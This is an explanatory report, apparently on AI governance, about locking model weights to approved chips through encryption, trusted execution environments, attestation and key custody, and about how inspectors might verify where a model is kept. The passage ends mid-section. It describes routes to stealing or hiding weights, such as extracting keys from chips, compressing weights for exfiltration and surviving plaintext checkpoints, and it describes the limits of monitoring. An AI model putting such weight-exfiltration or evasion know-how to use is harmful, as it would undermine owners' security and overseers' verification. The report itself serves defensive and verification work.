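# Hardware-locked model weights: encrypting AI models to approved chips and keeping custody of the keys

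## Encrypted weights, keys and attested accelerators

Hardware-locked weights are encrypted AI model weights whose decryption key is released only to approved chips. Before a chip gets the key, it has to supply evidence of what it is and what software it has loaded. AI companies are interested in the idea because they want to run their models on other people's machines without handing the models over. Researchers who study international agreements on AI are interested because they want one state to be able to check that another has kept a dangerous model where it promised to keep it. Both groups hope that if only a few devices can decrypt a file, the number of copies will matter much less, and whoever does the checking can watch the keys instead of the copies.

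### A model as a file

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

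Nearly all the expense of building a model goes into its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief who copies the weights avoids. The thief then needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it (inference). RAND put the cost of inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The architecture is the plan of which numbers to multiply in which order. It is short, many engineers know it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. RAND pointed to one past leak, or two on a looser count, involving a model that was then among the best in the world, and nobody could undo the damage.

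A copy of the weights also gives its holder more access than a paying customer gets. The provider of an online service limits the number of queries and what the model returns. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) notes, in a discussion of data protection, that an attacker with the weights can run any number of queries and inspect the model itself, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are out.

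### Keys, and keys for keys

Symmetric encryption uses one secret number, the key, both to scramble a file and to restore it. The usual cipher is AES, with keys of 128 or 256 bits. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many to try, so the scrambled file (the ciphertext) is unreadable without the key. The owner can therefore keep the ciphertext in ordinary cloud storage, with less protection than the unencrypted weights would need. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, in which a thief stores the stolen ciphertext until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher.

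Large systems usually add a second layer, called envelope encryption. The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a wrapping key, and stores both results together. To use the model, a machine first has the data key decrypted with the wrapping key, then uses the data key to decrypt the weights. The wrapping key can stay inside one well-guarded device that never has to process the terabytes of weights, and replacing it means re-encrypting 32 bytes instead of the whole model. But replacing the wrapping key doesn't stop anyone who copied the data key from decrypting every old copy of the encrypted weights.

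Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys. Anyone may know the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. An accelerator (a chip built for AI computation) can therefore generate a new pair, send out the public key, and receive the data key encrypted with it, even over a network that an attacker controls.

The same mathematics makes digital signatures possible. The holder of a private key computes a signature on a document, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the document has not changed since. A manufacturer can sign a statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain chip, and anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then trust signatures from that chip.

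### Why encrypting the stored file is not enough

Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and data in transit, but model weights have to be decrypted when the model runs. A processor multiplies inputs by weights, and it needs the actual values of both. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that inference requires full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. On an ordinary server, the weights therefore sit unencrypted in memory for as long as the model is in use. Cloud machines run under a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several tenants. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that a conventional hypervisor can read and write all of a tenant's memory. The hypervisor's operator can therefore copy the weights even if they are encrypted on disk.

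Homomorphic encryption is a possible way round this. It allows a computer to add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer, which the key holder then decrypts. Progress has been quick. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an encrypted 128-token prompt through Llama-3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights, in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 accelerator. An earlier method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, report 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times cover reading the prompt, not writing out a full reply. Without encryption, reading the prompt takes roughly two trillion arithmetic operations (two per weight per token), which an H100 completes in hundredths of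 a second, so encryption still makes the job thousands of times slower.

The bigger problem here is that these systems are designed to protect the user's prompt rather than the weights. Fan and colleagues expressly leave the weights unprotected, in plaintext on the server. Encrypting the weights as well would turn many multiplications of an encrypted number by a plain one into multiplications of two encrypted numbers, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes as needing substantially more computation. Model size is another obstacle. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text homomorphically, went no further than the same eight-billion-weight model, and the largest models have perhaps a hundred times as many weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged computation on encrypted data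 still inefficient at the scale of large language models, and the newer timings are better but still far from efficient.

### Trusted execution environments, attestation and key modules

Because the weights must be unencrypted somewhere, practical designs try to keep that place small. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is an isolated area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) presents it as the missing third layer after encryption in storage and in transit. Asad and colleagues describe AMD's version, in which the processor encrypts each protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never possesses, and hardware checks detect tampering. Some accelerators, including the H100, have similar features, so that plaintext weights exist only in the accelerator's private memory. Irregular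 (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that the computation inside still runs on unencrypted weights but cannot be seen from outside.

Asad and colleagues say that the user of such a machine must trust AMD's manufacturing, firmware and key management, and must trust whoever physically holds the machine not to attack the silicon with probes and similar equipment. The host can also switch the machine off at any time.

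Attestation lets a remote party check what software a protected machine is running. When the machine starts, a separate security processor on the chip computes a measurement of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. It then signs a report containing the measurement, using a key derived from fuses that the manufacturer set in the chip. The recipient checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. For hardware-locked weights, the recipient is the key server, which releases the data key only if the report passes. The report only identifies the code, so it will still pass if the approved program has a flaw or a back door that nobody noticed.

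A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that creates, stores and uses keys without revealing them in plaintext. Other computers can send it requests to unwrap a data key or sign a message, but they cannot retrieve the wrapping key. Independent laboratories certify some of these devices. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with an HSM or any well-built key management system, decryption depends on authorisation under the system's policy rather than knowledge of the key. This helps against an attacker looking for a key file, but not against an administrator who can edit the policy.

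### An inspector's visit

Suppose a developer has promised to keep a model in one data centre, and an inspector asks it to show that the model has not been moved or copied elsewhere.

Under file custody, the developer has to account for every copy of the weights. It can easily show an inspector the copy it has, but she also needs evidence that there are no undisclosed copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests confining the weights to a small number of sites with very strong security, including against insiders, that another party can verify. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a monitoring scheme in which the inspector's side captures, fingerprints and timestamps all traffic in and out of the data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic.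 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would add up signed receipts for everything a set of chips has done, to support claims about what they have not done. All of these measures work only where the equipment is installed and only from the day it is installed, so they would not record a disk that left the building a month earlier. The file may also be easier to smuggle than its size suggests. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker can compress weights heavily before sneaking them out over a network.

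Under key custody, the inspector instead asks where the data key was generated, which devices have held it, and to which accelerators the key server has released it. If the answers are good, a copy of the encrypted file in another country need not worry her much. Examining a few devices and a log is a far smaller job than searching every disk the developer might own.

Her conclusion rests on two assumptions, either of which could be false. The first is that no plaintext copy survives from before the encryption. Training normally happens outside a TEE, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that the finished weights then exist unencrypted in the owner's storage until someone encrypts them. The second is that no other copy of the key exists. A 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal characters, short enough to fit on a business card. RAND counted the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender,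 because large transfers are easier to notice, and thought the architecture harder to protect partly because an engineer can memorize it. By that reasoning, a key is very hard to keep track of. Unlike weights, which take months to produce on thousands of machines, a key can be generated inside a single device and never leave it, but the inspector still has to find out whether this key was handled that way.

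### Thief, host and owner

How well any of this works depends on who is trying to defeat it, and the three plausible adversaries start from very different positions.

An outside thief, who may be a criminal group or the intelligence service of a powerful state, has to break in or recruit an insider to get the weights. RAND recommends its two highest security levels for models whose theft would be dangerous. These levels are meant to withstand state-sponsored groups and, at the top level, the most capable nation-states. Locking the weights helps most obviously against outside thieves, because a thief who copies the files from a storage account gets only ciphertext. To get usable weights, the thief must also obtain the key or attack a machine while the model is running on it.

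The host runs the machines, so it does not need to break in. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, and the start-up Mithril Security built a demonstration in which a custodian leases a valuable model to a borrower, who runs it on the borrower's own infrastructure but must not get at the weights. TEEs exist largely to deal with such hosts. However, Asad and colleagues note that in today's clouds the company that operates the hypervisor usually also has physical charge of the hardware, and that AMD's design distrusts it as operator of the hypervisor but trusts it with the hardware. That trust may be reasonable for a large cloud company with a reputation to lose, but it is much less so for a rival government with a laboratory.

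The third adversary is the owner, who holds the model lawfully but wants to break a promise about it, for instance by running it in secret at an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a Prover, here the owner, that tries to show compliance, perhaps falsely, and a Verifier that tries to find out whether it has complied. Commercial confidential computing is mostly not designed to guard against this adversary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that each party treats the others as threats, but they aim to protect the owner's weights. They advise against leaving the key system with anyone but the owner if only software policies protect it, which would leave the keys with the very party an inspector suspects. For the most dangerous models, they mention keeping the weights from the owner too, by training the model and encrypting its weights inside a TEE, but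 they don't cover how to design such a system. A developer with its own data centres is both owner and host, so it has both the keys and the physical machines.

Whether hardware-locking is worthwhile therefore depends on how much it reduces a stolen copy's value to the thief, given that the key may leak and the plaintext may be obtainable elsewhere. It also depends on whether a verifier can establish who holds the keys any better than she could establish who holds the files. Hardware-locking may make a stolen copy unusable without helping the verifier determine what the owner has kept.

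## Choosing what to lock: the published proposals

Most proposals for locking weights to hardware are meant either to protect the owner from thieves and hosts or to hold the owner to a promise. The two kinds of design use the same parts but differ in who holds the key, which chips can get it, and what an outsider can check.

### Before encryption: logs on the chip

The nearest thing to a precursor, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), was about constraining the owner and did not involve locking weights. It proposed a way to check that a developer had followed rules on large training runs. Each chip would keep a log containing hashes (short fingerprints) of the weights as they changed during training. An inspector would choose a sample of chips and either visit them or have them shipped to a neutral site. For each chip, the inspector would confirm the serial number, compare the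 logged hashes with the developer's account of its training, and look for signs of tampering with the logging.

The proposal accepted that a developer with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation and firmware checks. It relied on later inspection to catch tampering, since most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. This works well for a log, because the damaged chip is evidence of cheating, but less well for a lock, because the weights may already have leaked by the time an inspector finds the damage, and the leak can't be undone.

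### Keeping thieves and hosts out

A 2024 RAND report on model weights defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that companies can use to assess themselves. Each level describes the attacker that a developer should be able to withstand. A developer at SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly the intelligence services of major states. A developer at SL5 could plausibly stop even an operation that the best of those institutions treat as a top priority. The same foreign agency may therefore fail against an SL4 developer in a standard operation but succeed if its government makes stealing the model a top priority.

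*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) counts 167 measures that RAND also recommended for protecting the weights, and highlights one that amounts to hardware-locking, in which the weights are encrypted and only a verified enclave can decrypt them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls such an arrangement an important step for companies trying to reach SL5, since a thief would have to break the same protections that keep users' queries private. But SL4 and SL5 both grade a developer's defences against other people, so a company could reach SL5 and use the same security to hide a model from an inspector.

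OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) calls for something close to a full lock. Accelerators would be able to prove they are authentic, and weights would stay encrypted until a GPU loads them. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so the owner of the weights could encrypt them for one GPU or a group of GPUs, and only those belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them.

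OpenAI's reasoning starts from the fact that weights, unlike some other valuable secrets, have to be online. Customers' requests must reach a machine that has the weights loaded, and researchers need them to develop new models. The root keys that certify websites and the keys to a cryptocurrency fortune can be kept in a guarded device with no Internet connection. Encrypting the weights for particular GPUs doesn't remove the need to keep them online, but it protects the copies in storage.

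OpenAI also wanted outside audits, to reassure AI developers that their infrastructure providers were protecting the developers' property. A treaty inspector would instead need to check the developer, and the scheme offers very little help with that, since OpenAI would presumably decide for itself which parties count as authorised.

OpenAI did not claim to have built any of this. It described confidential computing for GPUs as nascent, noted that vulnerabilities had been found in the CPU versions, and called success "far from given". Its later security statement for OpenAI for Countries, a programme of partnerships with governments, lists hardware-backed security among its protections but gives no further detail.

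*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind in April 2025, considers how much of a model's life the lock should cover. It describes the finished weights as an attacker's most likely immediate target. The paper says an enclave could in principle protect a model from the start of training through to inference, but inference is easier to protect because training inside enclaves needs larger changes to infrastructure and makes models harder to train and debug. It also notes that an attacker who can only send queries to a model may, over time, recover approximate weights or train an imitation from its answers, which locking the file doesn't prevent.

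*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, recommends confidential computing to governments as well as companies and extends it to training code. It also calls for narrow input and output channels around the enclave. Without them, a flawed but approved program could write the weights somewhere unprotected. Not all existing accelerators fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic has been exploring a small trusted program to load the weights.

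Some of the most detailed recent designs are for much smaller machines, where the host is whoever holds the device. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (October 2026), a distributor sends an encrypted model to a device, and the protected part of the device's processor derives the key from a secret that no other part can read. The design assumes that attackers will get the encrypted file. It uses authenticated encryption, which rejects altered ciphertext, because an attacker could otherwise flip bits in the file, watch how the model's answers change, and perhaps work out the weights.

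*Tessera* (2026) is a design for small accelerators that share memory with the main processor. The manufacturer installs an identity key pair in each device, and each loading of a model uses its own key. The current version doesn't check the integrity of the encrypted weights in memory, so someone able to write to the memory chips could corrupt the model undetected. The weights would stay secret, but the corruption would endanger people who rely on the device's answers. Neither design is meant to let an outsider find out what the model's owner has done with its own copy.

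An owner can also lock only part of a model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes TBNet, which splits a network into two branches and runs one inside the TEE. Results pass only from the exposed branch to the protected one. The paper concludes that TEE-based governance is workable now for smaller models, but that the largest models need the same protection to extend to GPUs.

A more drastic option is to build the weights into the chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* cites the company Taalas, whose inference chips each carry one model permanently and produce about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. The chip needs no decryption key that could be stolen. But whoever ordered the chips must have had the weights as an ordinary file, and may still have them.

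### Holding the owner to a promise

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, proposes using the lock to find out where a model is running. If two states agree that a model may run only under supervision, an inspector can't check the supervision unless she knows about every machine that runs the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest encrypting the weights with the public keys of the chips they will later run on. Only those chips could decrypt the weights, so an inspector who knew where the chips were would know where the model was.

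This requires a list of individual chips, which is stricter than most owners would like. A company renting cloud capacity would rather have its key server accept any accelerator of an approved type running approved software, so that it can replace a broken machine or move to another data centre without asking anyone. An inspector would prefer the list, because accepting every genuine accelerator of one type would include many chips in places she will never see. The list can be easy to maintain, since adding a chip only requires encrypting the small data key once more.

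Scher and Thiergart warn that the idea is unlikely to survive physical attacks that extract a chip's private key, unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. The attacker they have in mind is a well-resourced state that owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory. They think file custody at a few monitored sites is more promising, and they rate the feasibility of confining weights to the data centre that trained them as medium, with one to five years of development.

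Model locking goes further, because the encryption starts during training. Petrie and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as one use of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a FlexHEG as a sealed, tamper-proof box containing an AI chip and a small supervising processor that monitors the chip's instructions and data transfers. For model locking, the supervising processor would encrypt any weights that leave the chip. Researchers could train and test a model on this hardware, but nobody could deploy it elsewhere or hand it to anyone else until a third party approved.

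Al Ramiah and colleagues included model locking in their plan for a worldwide "pause button" on dangerous AI training. A national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators would control the decryption keys and release one only after assessing the model's risks. More elaborate versions could require several parties to agree to a key's release.

This arrangement deals with two weaknesses of the owner-protecting designs, since the owner doesn't control the key and, if the hardware works, plaintext weights never leave the chips. But Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking doesn't prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model. The developer can still use it internally, including for secret research, without asking for the key.

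The proposed checks have a similar weakness. Auditors would confirm that high-risk projects use locking hardware, and regulators would watch for models released publicly without approval. Unauthorised public releases are easy to notice, but a secret training run on ordinary chips could be missed because auditors can only visit projects they know about. The proposal is therefore for governments to restrict large or high-risk training to chips with the lock, but someone would then have to find all the other chips.

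Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that the remaining research will take one to five years, citing Scher and Thiergart. The page they cite appears to be the entry on keeping weights inside the data centre where they were trained, so the estimate may apply to a different mechanism.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a sealed enclosure might protect a key. The design uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny accidental variations in a physical object into a number that a copy of the object can't reproduce. The device would derive its key from the enclosure around it, so the key would depend on the enclosure staying intact. The circuit that senses the enclosure would also monitor for intrusion, and would delete the key and any decrypted data if it detected one.

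None of these owner-binding locks is ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The list includes several components of locked weights, but not locked weights themselves, and the ratings depend heavily on the adversary. Ansari rates remote attestation as near-term if it builds on existing commercial TEEs, meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Attestation "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a state that physically holds the chip, and so do FlexHEG-based claims. Ansari rates a scheme in which several parties must sign before a training run can start as speculative, and physical inspection of data centres as currently deployable.

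Some of Ansari's caution about TEEs may be out of date. He writes that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet cover workloads spread across several GPUs, but his source is a 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues, which also said that Nvidia had suggested adding this in its next generation. His concern about physical attack doesn't depend on whether multi-GPU workloads are covered.

The table compares the main designs. Where a source leaves the key holder unstated, the entry gives the likeliest reading.

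| Proposal | Whom it keeps out | Who holds the key | Which chips qualify | What a third party can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* | Nobody; it records training | No decryption key | Chips with protected logs | Logged hashes against the declared training, and signs of tampering |
| OpenAI | Intruders and unauthorised cloud staff | The owner, by implication | Attested GPUs of authorised parties | The host's security, on the owner's behalf |
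| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Attackers and insiders who get past other defences | The owner, by implication | CPUs and GPUs with enclaves | That an enclave is genuine and runs the expected code |
| *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* | Whoever controls the device outside its protected area | The device's protected area | Devices containing the right secret | Nothing about the owner's other copies |
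| Scher and Thiergart | Anyone without a listed chip | Each listed chip | Individually listed, hardened chips | Where the listed chips are |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Outsiders; the developer only when it wants to release the model | A regulator, treaty body or group of evaluators | Chips with a secure processor | Whether known projects use the lock, and whether locked models appear in public |

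### What only a bound owner has to prove

A company that rents accelerators from a cloud provider can check each accelerator's attestation before releasing the data key. The company needs no proof about its own conduct, because it generated the key and has no reason to deceive itself. The lock still works against the cloud provider even if the company keeps a plaintext backup in a safe.

If the company promises a government to keep the model in one building, a backup in a safe across town breaks that promise, even though every attestation from the building's accelerators is still true. The government needs evidence that no other usable copy exists, which the company never had to produce when it was only worried about the cloud provider.

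Inspectors also need to know that the locked model is the right one. An owner could encrypt an older, weaker model, show inspectors that it is securely locked, and run the better model elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart describe a partial remedy. A trusted execution environment (TEE) computes a hash of the weights during an official evaluation, and inspectors compare it with the hash of the model in use. To tie that hash to the training run, inspectors would repeat parts of the training and compare the results. They rate this approach as medium feasibility, estimate that it would take one to four years, and are unsure whether existing AI chips can be made secure enough. A match identifies only the model that the owner presents, so the owner could still be running a different one elsewhere.

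An owner who locks a model to guard against theft should be able to add chips to the approved list at will. But if the lock is meant to restrain the owner, any addition could itself be a violation, so someone else has to approve it or at least see a record of it that the owner cannot edit.

The suspect also holds the chips. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance need not be perfectly tamper-proof. A state laboratory could open and modify a few chips, but doing it to thousands is economically implausible, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors do. This argument is persuasive for a limit on training, where a cheat has to defeat the limit on every chip in a large cluster, but much less so for locked weights. A state that extracts the key from a single approved chip can decrypt the weights and run them on any suitable hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms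 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests varying the design of chips so that any one attack works on only a fraction of them, but an attack that works on even a small fraction would be enough to unlock the weights.

Encrypting the weights as training produces them would at least spare an inspector from searching for earlier unencrypted copies. Model locking would encrypt them this way, and so would a TEE that covered all of training. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues describe FlexHEGs as not yet available, and Google DeepMind expects enclaves to make training harder. In the other designs, the owner locks a finished model. By then, Google DeepMind notes, the work of many teams has given many people access to the weights.

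## Protecting the weights before they are encrypted

A model's weights start as random numbers and become worth stealing over weeks or months of training. Most of the proposed designs encrypt them only after training, so until then they exist in plaintext in many places. Any copy that survives from this period will run on ordinary chips, even if the owner encrypts the finished file.

### Where the plaintext is

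During training, the current weights sit in the accelerators' memory. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement for models small enough to fit on one accelerator. Every accelerator has a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the data. Each one computes how its data should change the weights (the gradients), and they exchange these so that the copies stay identical. Anyone who knew the starting weights and recorded all this traffic could in principle repeat the updates and get the same model. Engineers have to split a larger model into shards, one per accelerator, and some ways of splitting it also send the weights themselves between chips.

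Accelerators fail, so the training program regularly saves its state to disk as a checkpoint from which the run can resume. Researchers often keep checkpoints after the run ends, to study how the model developed or to restart training from a point before a mistake.

More copies appear after the main training ends. Fine-tuning, or further training on narrower data, produces variants of the model. Engineers make quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits so the model is cheaper to run. Evaluators load a copy to test it for dangerous abilities, researchers keep working copies for experiments, and storage systems make backups. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can undo the protection a model has while it is running.

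The variants also make it harder for an inspector to identify models by their hashes. Quantizing a model changes nearly every stored number, so the quantized file has a different hash even though the model behaves almost like the original.

### An illustrative training run

As an illustration, suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every four hours. Each checkpoint stores every weight as a four-byte (32-bit) number, plus two more four-byte numbers per weight that the optimizer (the part of the training program that adjusts the weights) needs to resume training. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB per checkpoint. The run produces 540 checkpoints, or about 6.5 petabytes if the developer keeps them all.

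A thief needs far less than that, because the optimizer state only matters for further training and the weights from one late checkpoint are enough. Those weights take up 4 TB as stored, 2 TB at two bytes per weight, and 500 GB at four bits per weight. The last nine days produce 54 checkpoints, and any of them is probably close in quality to the final model.

The developer would probably delete most checkpoints during training. If it keeps one a week, or 13 in total, an inspector who arrives afterwards has only the developer's word that the other 527 are gone. Even an honest developer could miss some. Suppose it tries to destroy all 540 and, for each one, independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing a copy. The chance that at least one checkpoint survives is then 1 − 0.999^540, or about 42%. Many of the 540 would be early checkpoints of little value, but the chance that at least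 one of the last 54 survives is still about 5%.

### Hardening the training, then destroying the plaintext

Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two remedies for the most dangerous models. The simpler one is to harden the servers that train, finish and encrypt the model, then destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. They call this "best-effort" and note that any unencrypted copy left behind may be easier to steal than the protected version.

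OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes some of the company's hardening measures in mid-2024. More than one person had to approve access to storage containing sensitive model weights, and access to sensitive resources expired unless somebody renewed it. The research network blocked outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. Internal and external teams attacked the environment to test it. But OpenAI also wrote that research needs rapid changes to the infrastructure, and that allowing exceptions was sometimes vital if other controls compensated for them.

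These controls limit who can reach the weights, but an approved researcher may still be able to copy them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests reducing the number of people who can access weights on their own authority. Researchers would normally work through interfaces that security staff can harden, without handling the files directly. This would reduce the number of working copies, which are probably the hardest plaintext to track because many people have reasons to make them.

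Checkpoints are easier to destroy if the developer has encrypted every one on disk from the beginning with an ordinary storage key. Destroying that key makes all the stored checkpoints and their backups unreadable at once. It doesn't affect copies that somebody has already decrypted and moved elsewhere, and an inspector would have to trust that nobody had kept a copy of the key.

Hardening the servers that hold the unencrypted weights, then destroying those copies, is well worth doing for an owner worried about theft, and it needs no new hardware. It gives an inspector much less assurance, because the party under inspection runs the servers, writes the access logs and carries out the destruction. Even if she watches a technician shred a disk, she can't know what was on any disks she wasn't shown.

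### Training inside trusted hardware

The other remedy is to train and finish the model inside a TEE and encrypt the weights before they leave it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't cover the security of the links between accelerators. Securing those links is a large part of the difficulty, since a big training run uses thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange data.

Lee and colleagues explain why this has a high overhead. Only the processor packages are trusted, so a chip must encrypt and authenticate every message that leaves its package, and the receiver must decrypt and check it. Accelerators usually combine gradients by passing them around a ring. With N accelerators, this takes N − 1 steps to add the gradients and another N − 1 to distribute the totals, so four accelerators need six protected steps and eight need 14. Training programs also split the gradients into many small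 messages so that they can send some while still computing others, and each message adds its own security overhead.

In tests on four GPUs, protected training took an average of 8.68 times as long per iteration as unprotected training. For GPT-2-XL, a small language model by today's standards, it took 41.6 times as long. Sending gradients in larger batches reduced the slowdown to 3.03 times, but at that rate a 90-day run would still take about nine months.

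Newer hardware performs much better. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares training with and without protection on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs in one server. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13%. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion weights, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It rose to 24% for the 41-billion-weight model when the larger calculations used 8-bit numbers. Calculations with 8-bit numbers take less time, so the encrypted communication accounts for more of each step.

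Part of the improvement probably comes from NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. According to a reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, NVLink on the Blackwell generation has dedicated hardware that encrypts at close to full speed. The two studies also split the training differently, so their results don't isolate the difference between GPU generations. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured performance but did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

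A slowdown of 11% to 13% would add 10 to 12 days to the 90-day run. A developer could accept that delay, but the figure may not hold beyond one server. Normally, a network card reads data straight from a GPU's memory and sends it to another server, a method called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted path that carries roughly 10 GB a second for each GPU. By comparison, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks provide 200 GB (1.6 terabits) a second of network bandwidth for each GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much confidential mode slows training across servers.

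The protection also does not automatically cover a whole cluster. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential computing software require all the GPUs in a multi-GPU server to belong to a single confidential virtual machine. A run on thousands of GPUs would therefore involve hundreds of these machines, which would have to check one another's attestations and agree on keys before exchanging weights.

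NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation may remove some of these limits. VentureBeat reported in January 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA calls it the first rack-scale platform for confidential computing. For traffic between racks, NVIDIA says its ConnectX-9 network cards can speed up encryption of communication between GPUs. These product descriptions don't include measurements of the performance overhead for training.

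| Link | Encryption | Measured cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPU to main processor | Yes, on the H100, H200 and B200 | Small on the B200, where communication between GPUs accounts for nearly all the cost |
| GPU to GPU in one H100 or H200 server | No, in the eight-GPU mode; NVIDIA left it out for speed | None published for this mode |
| GPU to GPU in one B200 server | Yes | 11% to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |
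| Server to server, B200 | Direct path blocked; data must go through the main processors | Not measured |
| GPU to GPU in one Vera Rubin rack | Yes, according to Nvidia | None published |
| Rack to rack, Vera Rubin | Available on the network cards, according to Nvidia | None published |

Published measurements of confidential training on more than eight GPUs are hard to find. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but its published tests cover inference, where the overhead is lower. Larger private tests may exist, but on the public evidence, a leading developer needs at least several hundred times as many chips as the measurements cover.

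Administrators may also have access inside the protected area. Cloud operators often manage programs on many servers with software called Kubernetes. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read sensitive data there, even though the machine's memory is encrypted against the host. Their system releases keys only to a particular attested application and disables the functions that would let an administrator dump its memory. They intend it for training as well as inference, although they tested its speed by running a small model on a single H200.

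The administrators and researchers who train a model usually work for its owner, so a TEE meant to restrain the owner must also keep them out, though they normally have good reason to look inside. This makes their work harder. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling and some of the GPU's timers, which engineers use to find out why a run is slow, to stop protected data from leaking through them.

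### When the lock comes after training

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on ordinary servers, then invites an inspector to watch it encrypt the model, and does everything correctly from then on.

The inspector can conclude that the encrypted model is under control, but she learns nothing about earlier copies, because a hidden checkpoint would leave the attestations and logs unchanged. If she thought before the ceremony that there was a 30% chance of a hidden copy, she should still think so afterwards. Years of flawless records from the key server wouldn't change that estimate, except perhaps as evidence that the developer is generally honest.

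Evidence about the training period has to be recorded at the time. Monitoring equipment that the inspector's side installed before the run began could provide some of it, and so could attested records from the chips.

An owner trying to stop thieves is in a better position. The unencrypted weights are exposed during training and testing, perhaps for several months at a few sites, but a model in use may spend years in many data centres. Locking the weights after testing therefore still removes most of the opportunities for theft, provided the owner deletes the unencrypted copies left over from training.

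### Encrypting from the first step

The weights could be locked before training ends. If, from the first training step, the hardware applied the model locking that Al Ramiah and colleagues adopted, every checkpoint would be encrypted.

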